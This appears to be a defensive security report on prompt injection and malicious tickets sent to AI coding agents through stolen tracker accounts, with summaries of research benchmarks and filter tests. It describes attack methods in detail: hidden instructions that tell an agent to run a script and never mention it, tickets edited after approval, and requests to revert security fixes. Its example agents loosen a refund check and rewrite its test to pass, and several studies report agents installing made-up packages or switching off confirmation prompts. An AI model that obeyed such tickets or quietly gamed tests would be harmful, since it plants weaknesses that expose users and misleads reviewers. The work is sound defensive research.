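| Supplier's or contractor's account | No effect by default | Access unless the company adds a separate policy |
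| Ticket sent by email, portal or copying workflow | No effect | Text from people who never log in |
| Deceived help desk or recruited insider | No effect | A login that looks genuine |
| Control of the identity provider | No effect | Access to every connected service |

SSO would most clearly help against a stolen password like the one from 2021. When a company enforces SSO, the old Atlassian password stops working and Atlassian sends the user to the identity provider instead. Malware may have stolen the identity provider's password as well, but the thief would still need the second factor. Whether SSO stops phishing depends on the kind of second factor. An attacker can collect a one-time code through a fake login page and use it immediately, but a hardware key works only with the real site's address.

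**Live sessions.** A thief who copies a session cookie skips all the login checks, because the employee has already passed them. Infostealers collect cookies along with passwords, and the link in Apache's 2010 ticket stole only cookies. Companies can limit how long a stolen cookie works. Atlassian's *Authentication policy settings for your organizations* describes limits on idle time and total session length, and a reset that logs out everyone under a policy in about ten minutes. On GitHub, the identity provider sets the period between logins, and an older version of GitHub's *About identity and access management with SAML single sign-on* gives 24 hours as typical.

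A day is long enough to file many tickets. The thief may also be able to use the session to create an API token, Atlassian's name for a personal access token, and so keep access after the session ends. Switching on SSO does not end open sessions, so an intruder who logged in beforehand stays logged in until the session expires or an administrator resets it.

Atlassian says that personal API tokens, and the scripts that use them, keep working when a company enforces SAML. Tokens are allowed by default, but administrators can block them, which takes up to ten minutes to take effect. A new token lasts a year unless the company sets a period between 1 and 365 days or lets tokens last forever. Few companies with automated pipelines could block tokens entirely without breaking something, so a shorter expiry is probably more realistic.

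GitHub is stricter about tokens. If an organization uses SSO, members must authorize each personal access token for that organization before it can reach protected content, according to GitHub's *About authentication with single sign-on*. They must also have logged in through the identity provider at least once. A token that a developer made for a hobby project and never authorized would therefore not give access to the employer's code. But many tokens that a thief would find on a work computer are used for work, and GitHub's *Authorizing a personal access token for use with single sign-on* says that a token stays authorized until someone revokes it.

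By default, organizations accept GitHub's newer "fine-grained" personal access tokens only if they expire within 366 days, while older "classic" tokens need no expiry date, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*. An administrator can set a maximum lifetime for both types. GitHub then blocks tokens that exceed the limit from accessing the organization but does not revoke them, so they can still be used to reach whatever else the member has access to.

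**Programs and apps.** A program can't answer a request for a second factor, so vendors let programs sign in other ways. Tokens that GitHub issues to an installed app need no SSO authorization, according to GitHub. Atlassian's service accounts have no password, and a company can't create them from its identity provider, according to Atlassian's *Understand service accounts*. The company therefore can't shut these accounts off through SSO, which lets it cut off an employee's access in one place. An administrator has to find and delete the account in Atlassian, which also deletes its credentials.

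Someone must first know that the token exists. Cloudflare's staff mistakenly thought their leftover credentials were unused. Atlassian now shows administrators when each service-account token was created, when it expires and when the account last used it, which would help to correct such mistakes. Snowflake's token may not have been a service-account token, though. Atlassian generates the email addresses of service accounts, but the account behind this token had an address on Snowflake's own domain, which suggests that a program was using an ordinary user account.

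**Accounts outside the company directory.** Atlassian applies a company's SSO only to addresses on domains the company has verified. Jaguar Land Rover could not have verified LG's domain, so the LG employees would have been external users in Atlassian's cloud. A company can require SSO from external users, but it has to set up a separate policy to do so. Atlassian says external users can also use API tokens by default. GitHub has made a similar exception for outside collaborators, who have access to particular repositories but don't belong to the organization. According to the older version of its SSO page, they need no company identity.

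Companies create some of these exceptions on purpose. Atlassian's *Understand authentication policies* suggests different login policies for contractors, partners and bot accounts. Atlassian also advises administrators to create a temporary administrator account on an unverified domain before they set up SSO, in case the configuration fails. It says they can remove the account's administrator rights once SSO works. If a company forgets to do this, it still has an administrator account that SSO doesn't protect.

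Many trackers accept tickets from people who have no account, through a customer portal or an email address. Snowflake's workflow, even when it worked as intended, let anyone with a free GitHub account put text into the company's internal Jira through GitHub issues. The workflow logged in as the quality-assurance account, so Jira would presumably have shown that account as the creator unless the workflow specified otherwise. A pipeline that trusts tickets based on their author could then treat a stranger's text as if a colleague had written it.

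With SSO, Jira and GitHub accept any login that the identity provider signs, so an attacker who controls the provider can enter every connected service as any employee. The Okta breach didn't go that far at Cloudflare, because the attacker's attempt to log in failed. But it was the second time a breach at Okta had affected Cloudflare, and Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials after finding the intruder. Most companies are probably still safer with one well-defended identity provider than with separate passwords in dozens of services, because the attacks in this section mostly began with ordinary credentials that someone had neglected. But they have to protect the provider's administrator accounts and help desk more carefully than anything else.

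### The link from Jira to GitHub

In some pipelines, a Jira login can also give access to GitHub. GitHub's app for Jira must match a user to a GitHub account before it can check their write access. It therefore prompts users to link the two accounts the first time they use Copilot in Jira, and to authorize the app for both GitHub and Atlassian.

If the GitHub organization uses SSO, the user needs an active SSO session there when authorizing the app. If an administrator later adds another SSO-protected organization to the app, users have to start a session for that organization before Copilot will work in its repositories. If a user can't assign tickets to Copilot but colleagues can, GitHub suggests signing out of SSO and back in, and possibly reauthorizing the app.

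GitHub's instructions don't require users to repeat these steps each time they assign a ticket. If an attacker steals the Jira session of a developer who connected the two accounts months earlier with a password and a hardware key, the attacker can probably use that existing authorization to assign a ticket to Copilot straight away. GitHub receives a request from a connected user with write access. The attacker never has to log in to GitHub, so the strength of GitHub's login doesn't matter.

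The support employee's account is less useful for this purpose. If its owner has never connected a GitHub account, an attacker who tries to assign a ticket to Copilot is asked to log in to GitHub. The attacker would then need a second stolen account, one with write access to the code. A Jira automation that runs on somebody else's GitHub connection may still let the attacker get around this.

A company that discovers a stolen developer account has to act in both Jira and GitHub. In Jira, it needs to reset the developer's sessions and revoke any API tokens, including ones the attacker may have created. On GitHub, an organization's owners can view and revoke a member's linked identity, active sessions and authorized credentials, according to the current version of GitHub's *About identity and access management with SAML single sign-on*. Changing the developer's password at the identity provider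 would not do any of this by itself, and a coding agent that had already started on the attacker's ticket could keep working.

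## What can a malicious ticket ask for?

An attacker who can send a ticket to a coding agent still has to keep people from noticing that it is harmful. Some attackers hide instructions where only the agent will read them, or change a ticket after a colleague has approved it. Others make the harmful request openly, by adding it as a requirement in a real bug report or presenting it as routine maintenance. Hiding mostly helps outsiders, while open requests are better suited to a stolen account.

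### Instructions that only the agent reads

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration of hidden instructions, from August 2025. A GitHub issue asked for Spanish and French versions of a small web application that the security company had built for the demonstration. A maintainer saw only this friendly request, but Copilot also received text that GitHub's page did not display because it was hidden in the markup for a picture.

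The hidden text imitated a conversation in which the user gave extra requirements and the agent agreed to them. Copilot could not reliably tell this from a real exchange. One requirement was to run a script, supposedly a security check, and never mention it. The script came from a GitHub address that Copilot's firewall allowed. It changed the project's lock file, which records the exact version and download address of every package the software uses, so that one ordinary package came from the attacker instead. After the maintainer merged the change and released the application, the attacker could run commands on the application's server.

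Trail of Bits designed the attack to survive a review. Translation plausibly needs a new package, so a reviewer would expect the lock file to change, and programmers rarely check the addresses in it.

GitHub already removed HTML comments, which browsers don't display, from issues before Copilot read them, so Trail of Bits had to hide its instructions elsewhere. GitHub now lists filtering hidden characters, such as text in an HTML comment, among Copilot's standard protections. Other GitHub products can read issues too. Orca Security used hidden instructions in an issue to take over a repository when Copilot read the issue inside Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment.

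Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents, and found 43 attacks. Thirty did not come from the repository owner's account, and at least 29 of those came from accounts with no connection to the project. The most common goal was to steal the agent's secrets, such as access tokens. In one attack that was closer to a feature request, a user of a small game bot asked for a new command and used hidden text to ask the agent to make that command secretly award the user a million points.

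When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline with HTML comments removed, none of the five models they tested carried out any of them. Their census counted only hidden text, so it could not have found harmful requests written in visible text.

### A ticket that changes after approval

An attacker can also change the ticket after the approver reads it and before the agent does. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Adnan Khan describes how he did this soon after GitHub released a preview of Copilot's coding agent in May 2025.

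Khan opened a harmless issue asking for a document about good development practices. When a maintainer assigned it to Copilot, a few seconds passed before Copilot read the text. An attacker could edit the issue in that gap, then restore the original wording and delete the record of the edit. The maintainer could not have caught the malicious version by reading more carefully, because it did not exist when they approved the issue. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

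In the edit, Khan told Copilot to add a workflow that passed the repository's secrets to code the attacker controlled. GitHub required a developer's approval for workflows that Copilot triggered, but not for those that other people triggered on Copilot's branch. The attacker could therefore start the workflow by opening a pull request from their own account.

GitHub closed that way of triggering the workflow within two days of Khan's report, and fixed the gap between assignment and reading in July 2025. *Split-Second Side Doors* describes how BoostSecurity independently found the same gap, which lasted about three seconds. GitHub told the company in November 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Khan had also reported a second, related flaw, which was still there when he tested it in December 2025. He has not published the details of that report.

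BoostSecurity traces the flaw to an approval that isn't tied to a fixed version of what was approved. It had found the same mistake in an NVIDIA bot that copied outsiders' code into a trusted area after a maintainer's comment. NVIDIA now requires the maintainer to include the identifier of the exact code version in that comment. Tickets don't normally have version identifiers, so a team would have to freeze the approved text some other way.

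GitHub's fix covers the seconds after assignment, but in a company the gap between approving a ticket and giving it to an agent can be much longer. A team may agree on a ticket in a planning meeting on Monday and assign it to an agent on Thursday without anyone rereading it. OpenAI's polling program, Symphony, may run several sessions on one ticket, so an edit between sessions could reach the agent even if the first session worked from the approved text. An outsider can usually edit only their own issues, but an attacker with a stolen employee account that can edit other people's tickets could add a sentence to one that a trusted colleague wrote and the team approved.

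### An extra requirement on a real report

A ticket can weaken security without mentioning it. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied requests for useful features that lead a model to drop a protection. They think this works because a ticket states what users want but usually omits security requirements. The model has learned secure coding habits from its training data, and a clear new requirement can override them.

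One of their tasks was to look up a student's record in a file by username and name. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, first wrote a safe version that kept the user's input separate from the search command. Li and colleagues then added one of three requirements:

- **A new feature.** The search should also find partial matches.
- **A limit on how the code is written.** It should be simple enough for auditors who aren't specialists to check line by line.
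- **An open trade-off.** Certain users should be able to put their own search logic into the input fields.

Each time, the model joined the user's input directly to the search command, which lets a malicious user rewrite the search and read other records. A safe program could have met either of the first two requirements. In the partial-match version, even the original exact search became unsafe. The trade-off type is easier for a reviewer to spot because the dangerous ability is in the request itself, but it also worked most often.

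The study assumes an outsider who files the whole request. Someone with a stolen account could instead add one line to a customer's real bug report. The agent would fix the bug, the reporter would confirm the fix, and the added line would look like part of the same job. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) covers a similar attack, in which an issue leads the agent to fix the reported bug correctly and add vulnerable code in the same patch.

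### A request to undo a fix, add a package or change the build

Security fixes often annoy people, which makes a request to remove one believable. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) generated such requests with a model small enough to run on a home computer. They gave the model the code change that had fixed a known vulnerability and told it to write like an irritated developer in a hurry.

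One report concerned Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A recent fix made Django reject text with a suspicious pattern of unclosed HTML tags. The report said that this was a security measure but that it broke legitimate pages, and it listed the lines to remove. It also suggested making the check optional as a compromise. The coding agent removed the check. Making it optional would have helped an attacker almost as much, because someone could then have switched it off.

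A software developer and a security specialist examined all the reports in the study and found them plausible at first glance. People who read more closely could have stopped most of them. Requests to send out the contents of the build environment were obviously wrong to anyone thinking about security, but developers write complaints about strict checks every week.

Requests for new packages are just as ordinary. Trail of Bits had to hide its instruction, but an attacker using a developer's stolen account could openly ask for a particular package by name. GitHub checks the packages that Copilot adds against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, so the attacker would need a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

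Changes to tests and build settings can do harm before anyone merges them. Some of the bug reports by Przymus and colleagues led the agent to write test code that would leak secrets when the project's automated tests ran, so rejecting the change afterward would be too late to prevent the leak. Khan warns that Copilot will still commit a malicious workflow if someone asks for one, although an attacker can no longer trigger it directly.

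### Why open requests suit a stolen account

An outsider hides instructions because a maintainer who saw them would not assign the issue. An attacker with an employee's account has less reason to hide them. Hiding them would also add risk, because GitHub's filter might remove the text, and a colleague who found it would know at once that something was wrong. A product manager, for example, has no reason to write invisible notes to an agent.

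A hidden-text filter has nothing to remove when the request is written openly in the ticket. The listed author is someone the team knows, and the request can match that person's job. A product manager can ask for fewer steps at checkout, a support employee can pass on a complaint that a check is too strict, and a developer can ask for a package or a change to the build.

The account also gives the attacker old tickets to draw on when writing a new one. These show how the account's owner writes, which customers are unhappy and which security checks have caused trouble. The intruder at Cloudflare, for example, read tickets about bypassing multi-factor login. Przymus and colleagues produced convincing reports from public code alone, so an attacker who can read a company's internal discussions should be able to write more convincing ones.

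If an attacker states the request openly in a ticket, colleagues can read it and object. This approach therefore works best where people have stopped reading tickets closely, and not having to do so is part of the appeal of an autonomous pipeline.

### Prompt injection or a bad order?

It isn't obvious that such a ticket is prompt injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make, however it is worded. In the paper's example, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and its user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. The buyer's figure is an injection, even if phrased as a fact, because buyers don't set the amount. If the user had asked only for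 the buyer's reason for wanting a refund, a false story about damage would be misinformation rather than injection, since the buyer is the right source for that answer.

By this definition, a support employee's ticket to rewrite the refund rules is an injection if support has no say over those rules. The same ticket is harder to classify when a thief files it from the account of the product manager in charge of refunds. The thief has no authority to change the rules, but the pipeline can identify only the account, which does have that authority.

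Indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through material it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) excludes a user's direct instructions from this category. An order in a ticket is therefore injected text if a developer asked the agent to summarize the week's tickets, but it is the agent's task if a polling program gave the agent the ticket as its task. Chang and colleagues add that trusting a source does not authorize everything in it, because the user's task and the system's policies still set limits.

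The request alone often doesn't show whether a ticket is malicious. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) pairs attacks from standard tests with innocent reasons for the same request. For example, deleting a user's GitLab project is an attack in one test, but it could also be the cleanup of a failed experiment.

Anyone who may assign issues in a GitHub repository can direct Copilot there. GitHub calls this "the intended model" in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. It classes steering Copilot through an issue's text as prompt injection, but pays for reports of it only if the agent crosses a security boundary, for example by reaching another repository or skipping a required review. If a malicious ticket leads only to an insecure pull request, GitHub considers Copilot to be working as designed and expects the reviewer to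 catch the problem.

An operator therefore gains little by telling a model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system first, then the developer, the user, and finally the tools that fetch outside material. When Trail of Bits had Copilot write out the text it was working from, the issue's title and description appeared in labeled sections, probably within a user's message. A ticket there ranks as the user's own request, and a model that ignored it would have no work to do. A ticket that arrives through a tool ranks lower, but the operator has still told the agent to carry it out.

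A separate detector has much the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-developed attack to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a perfect detector would show only that untrusted text is present, not whether anyone authorized the operation. When the text comes from a stolen account, the pipeline treats it as trusted.

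A model can still judge a request by what the change would do. Przymus and colleagues suggest giving agents fixed rules for each project, such as never changing login code and never reverting a fix for a known vulnerability. These rules work without knowing who wrote the ticket, because they apply equally to the lead developer and to someone using the lead developer's account. The drawback is that honest requests for such changes need another route. A company worried about stolen accounts will probably find it more useful to think of the ticket as a bad order, because that leads it to ask which changes no single account should be able to order.

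### A refund ticket at a payments company

Suppose a company processes card payments for shops. The shops' software sends refund requests to the company's refund endpoint, which rejects any refund to a card other than the one that paid. A Jira rule sends every ticket labeled "ready" to a coding agent. An attacker has stolen the Jira session of the product manager in charge of refunds.

The attacker searches Jira and finds a real complaint from a shop whose customers had closed their cards before their refunds arrived. The attacker then files a ticket in the product manager's usual format, with a link to the complaint. In it, the attacker requests that the refund endpoint accept a different card when the original is unavailable, and that it treat the shop's word as sufficient proof. If the company releases this change, anyone who controls a shop's account can send refunds to their own cards.

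The agent sees a clear task with a business reason and acceptance criteria. It finds the card check in the code and a test that confirms the endpoint rejects other cards. The ticket requires the opposite, so the agent loosens the check and rewrites the test to match. It might mention the risk of fraud in its summary, but nothing in the ticket suggests that someone other than the product manager wrote the ticket.

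The reviewer sees a short pull request that passes its tests and links to a ticket about a real complaint, filed from the product manager's account. A careful reviewer might comment on the ticket to ask whether the fraud team has agreed to the change. The attacker can answer "yes" from the same account, and the answer would look like confirmation.

The product manager may see nothing at first, since trackers don't always notify people of their own actions. The reviewer's question could reveal the attack if Jira emails it to the product manager, unless the attacker has turned off those notifications. Otherwise, the product manager may first notice the ticket in a list of finished work.

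The facts that would expose the ticket are all outside it:

| Fact | Where to find it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the ticket | The product manager, by phone or in person | The account is stolen |
| What the shop wanted | The shop, or the support employee who spoke to it | It wanted late refunds to arrive and never asked for a looser check |
| Why the check exists | The fraud team, or the code's history | The company added it after thieves sent refunds to their own cards |
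| Who may change the check | The company's refund policy | The fraud team must agree to any change |
| Where the request came from | Login and session records | The session was used from an unfamiliar computer or network |

A phone call is the quickest check, but the reviewer needs a reason to make it, and the attacker has written the ticket to avoid giving one. The refund policy is useful even when nobody is suspicious. If the fraud team must use its own accounts to approve every change to the card check, the product manager's account can't authorize the change alone. The ticket would then also be an injection by Zhang and colleagues' definition, whoever was using the account.

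## How often do coding agents carry out malicious tickets, and can filters spot them?

In the refund example, the coding agent does what the malicious ticket asks. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving agents malicious tickets, and they report attack success rates from under 10% to over 90%. Each rate is the share of attempts that met the researchers' own definition of success, and those definitions differ a lot. Some teams counted any patch (a set of code changes) that did what the attacker wanted, while others also required the patch to fix a real bug and pass the project's tests.

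### The first experiments

Przymus and colleagues, who generated the annoyed complaint about Django's HTML check, tested SWE-agent, a research agent that writes fixes for reported bugs. They gave it 51 malicious bug reports about five well-known Python projects, including Django. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. SWE-agent wrote a patch for every report, and two security experts judged that 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

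Thirteen of the 51 reports would only have wasted the developers' time. Some were requests for a file containing the digits of pi written out in English. All 13 worked. Of the 38 reports meant to create a security problem, 33 (87%) worked, including all ten requests for test code that would leak secrets and 13 of the 14 requests to undo a security fix.

A patch counted as a success even if it broke the project. When the researchers ran each project's own tests, 11 of those 38 patches failed, so a pipeline that rejects failing patches would probably have stopped some of the attacks.

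*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents*, tests a harder attack, in which the agent's patch fixes the reported bug but also adds a weakness. The method, SWExploit, starts with a real bug report and adds invented evidence, such as a false error message, suggesting that the program fails to handle a certain input. The agent then writes a new branch of code for that input, which introduces the weakness. Ordinary tests never reach this branch because it runs only when the program receives a particular piece of text. An AI model rewrites the report up to ten times, based on what the agent's patches contain.

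The team tested this on twelve combinations of three research agents and five older Claude and Gemini models, using bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection. A patch counted as vulnerable only if a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, found the weakness and other code in the program called the flawed code. Between 69% and 83% of patches met both conditions.

The highest figure in the paper, 91%, is the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct patches that were also vulnerable. Gemini fixed only 11% of the bugs in that test, so about 10% of its attempts produced a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent was more useful to the attacker because it fixed 45% of the bugs. A lower share of its correct patches, 87%, were vulnerable, but these made up about 39% of all its attempts.

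FCV-Attack (short for "functionally correct yet vulnerable"), which appeared at the ACL language-processing conference in 2026, has the same aim. The attacker gets one try and can't test different wordings on the agent first. In the designers' own tests, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time with GPT-5 mini in an agent called OpenHands, when the planted weakness exposed private information. Chen and colleagues ran it with other models and a different weakness, which lets an attacker run commands, and it produced vulnerable patches at most 8% of the time. Their adapted version of Przymus and colleagues' method did no better.

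Chen and colleagues explain that in these cases the agents often wrote the vulnerable function but never connected it to the rest of the program, which the researchers don't count as a success. The function would do no harm by itself, but someone with a stolen tracker account could file a later ticket asking an agent to call it.

### Fixing the bug and planting a weakness

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an agent's patch fixed the reported bug and whether it contained a security weakness. They took 150 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection, and had an AI model write five malicious versions of each report, producing a set of 750 tickets called SWEADV.

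Each ticket asks for the original fix and a small extra function. Depending on the version, that function runs commands, loads unsafe data, writes files wherever an attacker chooses, uses up the computer's resources, or protects sensitive values with weak hashing (a scrambling method that attackers can break). The researchers gave the tickets to mini-SWE-agent, a simple version of SWE-agent, and calculated three rates from the number of attempts, N:

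- **Fix rate = F/N.** F is the number of patches that pass the required tests, whether or not they contain the weakness.
- **Injection success rate = I/N.** I is the number of patches that contain the planted weakness and connect it to the repaired code, whether or not they pass the tests.
- **Attack success rate = S/N.** S is the number of patches that do both.

S can't be larger than F or I. The table's last column, S divided by F, is the share of passing patches that contained the weakness.

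| Model | Fix rate | Injection success rate | Attack success rate | Passing patches with the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it contained the weakness. If the two were independent, the attack success rate would equal the fix rate multiplied by the injection success rate. For GPT-5 mini that product is 51.9%, compared with an actual rate of 52.5%, and for the other two models it is also within one percentage point of the actual rate. A team that accepted only GPT-5 mini's passing patches would have had the weakness in 83% of them, compared with 82% of all its patches.

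These rates are for tickets that had been tested in advance. Trad and colleagues first tried each ticket on Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept it only if that model planted the weakness. Otherwise, they had the ticket rewritten and tried again. A patient attacker could do the same, but a first draft would probably work less often. On the same three models, tickets based on SWExploit, some of which the researchers had to reconstruct, succeeded only 18.8% to 26.4% of the time.

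The planted weaknesses also take their input from environment variables, which are settings on the computer where the program runs. Someone who can change these settings on a company's server has usually broken in already. So many of these weaknesses would be less useful to a thief than the looser card check in the refund example, which anyone with a shop's account could exploit.

Trad and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the 206 tickets that had worked on all three models. It fixed 98.1% of the bugs, and 85.4% of its patches both passed the tests and contained the weakness. The researchers suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. We can't tell from this test, because it used only tickets that had already worked on the other models. But even if the attack had failed on all the other tickets, it would have succeeded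 against Opus 4.5 on about 23% of the full 750.

### Tickets that make the agent act at once

A ticket can do harm before anyone sees a patch, for example by getting the agent to install a malicious package. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested such requests on three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex Desktop, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Cursor. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs (2,776 of 4,176, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*).

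The researchers started with six genuine issues from two Python projects and turned them into 696 malicious variants. They ran every variant on six combinations of agent and model. Vaughan's summary of *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) breaks the results down by what the attacker asked for:

| Request | Share carried out |
|---|---|
| Install a made-up package with a believable name | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings so that it stops asking for confirmation | 84.7% |
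| Create a hidden script disguised as a checking tool | 59.8% |
| Run a "diagnostic" that overloads the computer | 24.9% |

The agents complied most often with requests that looked most like normal work. Developers often install packages but rarely need to start thousands of processes at once.

The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-5.3 Codex carried out 84.8% of the requests, GPT-5.4 73.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.1%. The agent software around the model mattered much less. *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), an article by Hyrax, which sells code review software, notes that Cursor's rates with GPT-5.3 Codex and Sonnet 4.6 were the same as those models' overall rates.

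According to a later article by Vaughan, Sonnet 4.6 refused every request to create a hidden script or overload the computer, but still installed most of the packages and made most of the settings changes. The article's percentages for package installs and settings changes don't fit Sonnet's overall rate, so only the general pattern is reliable.

In 82.9% of the 1,400 runs where the attack failed, the model identified the request as harmful and refused it. In the rest, the model treated the request's source as untrustworthy, mainly when the source was an image's text description. The agent software blocked nothing by itself, and marking untrusted text to warn the model offered little protection.

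Hiding the request, translating it or changing the font made no difference either. This supports the idea that an attacker with a stolen account can state the request openly. It also means that many of the 696 variants tested almost the same thing, so the 4,176 runs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be. Promptfoo cautions that the results rest on six original issues and one developer prompt, and don't represent the mix of issues that real projects receive.

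### Does it matter that the request is in the ticket?

Attacks work much less often when the malicious material is in the code repository and the ticket itself is honest. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put malicious code in 20 real projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs to do there. An attack succeeded only if a test server received a secret that the researchers had placed in the agent's environment. Over 1,920 runs, the success rate depended heavily on the job:

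| Job | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% |

GPT-5.4 carried out 73.6% of the malicious requests in IssueTrojanBench but leaked the secret in only 8.6% of the bug fixes here. The difference is probably due to where the malicious text was placed, since tickets contain the agent's instructions and repository files usually don't.

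Other results suggest that placement only partly explains whether an attack works. In IssueTrojanBench, requests in code comments, PDFs and websites worked as often as requests in the issue itself, about 72% of the time. Only image descriptions did much worse, at 16.7%. Attacks in tickets can also fail badly. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 hidden attacks they had found on GitHub against five models, mostly newer than the ones in the other studies. The attacks worked on only one, a small, fast model that carried out 19% of them. Many of these attacks openly tried to steal secrets, which has little to do with sorting issues or fixing a bug.

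The agent's job probably explains more. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the malicious code took effect only if the agent ran the file containing it. An agent fixing a bug reads and edits selected parts of a project, so it may never run that file. An agent that has to run all the tests will run it, and was also less likely to notice anything wrong. The researchers saw the same pattern with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and another agent, although the overall rates differed.

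A ticket is still a better place than a file for an attacker to put a harmful request, because whoever writes the ticket chooses the agent's task and can make the harmful step the task itself. To measure how much placement alone matters, researchers would have to give one model the same harmful request in a ticket and in a file, with everything else unchanged. IssueTrojanBench comes closest to this test, but its agents found the non-ticket documents while working on an issue.

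Zhu and colleagues also tested whether security instructions help. When they told Codex, for example, not to run unverified code, it warned the user more often, but the attacks didn't clearly succeed less often. The warning often came after the malicious code had run.

### How well filters detect malicious tickets

A company can check a ticket before an agent starts on it, check the patch afterward, or both. Przymus and colleagues tried several filters on their 51 bug reports. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini model asked to look for anything suspicious, flagged 24 (47%). It caught 8 of the 10 requests for test code that leaks secrets, but only 6 of the 14 requests to undo a security fix.

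Ready-made safety filters did much worse. Meta's LlamaGuard, which screens for harmful content, flagged none of the reports, and its PromptGuard, which screens for attempts to manipulate a model, flagged three. A complaint about an annoying security check doesn't contain harmful language or an obvious trick.

The patches were also difficult to check. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, flagged none of the 51. Copilot's automatic review made security comments on 30, but a person would still have had to read those comments and decide whether they indicated an attack.

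Trad and colleagues asked four AI models to judge the SWEADV tickets, and the models were right only 44.5% of the time on average. Giving them a list of warning signs, such as weaker validation or behavior hidden behind a setting, raised accuracy to 62.3%. Static analysis tools did worse, with Semgrep flagging 31.6% to 39.6% of the patches from successful attacks and Bandit flagging 10.4% to 13.2%. When the models saw the ticket, the patch and the static analysis results, they averaged 65.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best judge, at 75.8%.

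Accuracy is a poor guide to how well such a filter would work in practice, because it depends on the share of test tickets that are malicious. The published scores for the ticket judges are consistent with a test set of 750 malicious tickets and 150 benign ones. If that was the mix, labeling every ticket malicious would have been 83% accurate, better than any of the judges that read only tickets.

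The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of malicious tickets that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught roughly 60% of the malicious tickets and wrongly flagged about 2% of the legitimate ones. It missed many attacks because it flagged tickets too sparingly.

The researchers examined 600 cases in which a judge with all the evidence missed an attack. In 359 of them, the judge mistook the harmful part for an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, it expected the ticket to state a malicious purpose, which a sensible attacker would leave out.

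Chen and colleagues had similar trouble detecting their own attack. Their best AI judge reached an F1 score of 0.68 out of 1. They also tried having a model reword each ticket before the agent read it, which can disrupt manipulation that depends on careful phrasing. In one test, this reduced the share of correct patches that contained a weakness only from 80% to 76%. Rewording keeps the ticket's request, which is the harmful part of this attack.

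### How many false alarms would a filter raise?

Nearly all of a company's tickets are honest, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that a company receives 100,000 tickets a year and that one in 10,000 is malicious. It then has ten malicious tickets and 99,990 honest ones. The chance that a flagged ticket is really malicious is:

*pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Here *p* is the share of tickets that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious tickets that the filter flags, and *f* is the share of honest tickets that it flags.

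Przymus and colleagues measured *f* by running their filters on 100 real issues from Requests, a Python project. The version of o4-mini that caught 47% of the attacks raised three false alarms. With *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.47 and *f* = 0.03, about 0.16% of alarms would be real. The table extends this calculation to a year for three of the filters, using the estimate above for Sonnet 4.6.

| Filter | Malicious tickets caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Alarms for each malicious ticket caught |
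|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | About 5 | 3,000 | 640 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | About 2 | 34,000 | 14,400 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with warning signs | About 6 | 2,000 | 330 |

The o4-mini filter would cost about $270 a year at the prices that Przymus and colleagues paid. But a person who spent five minutes on each alarm would spend 250 hours on false ones, and about half of the malicious tickets would still get through. For half of its alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest ticket in 21,000. A test on 100 issues is also far too small to measure *f* well, since three mistakes in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

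Nobody knows what share of tickets inside companies are malicious. On public GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. At that rate, a filter with a 3% error rate would raise about 99,000 false alarms for each attack. But that rate is weak evidence about private trackers, where someone with a stolen account would be working.

With a simpler filter, they searched a month of GitHub text for phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed some obvious noise, 123 possible attacks remained, of which 116 turned out to be false alarms when read. Some were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and 29 were reports or discussions of security problems. A company that builds security software would probably get false alarms of this last kind all the time.

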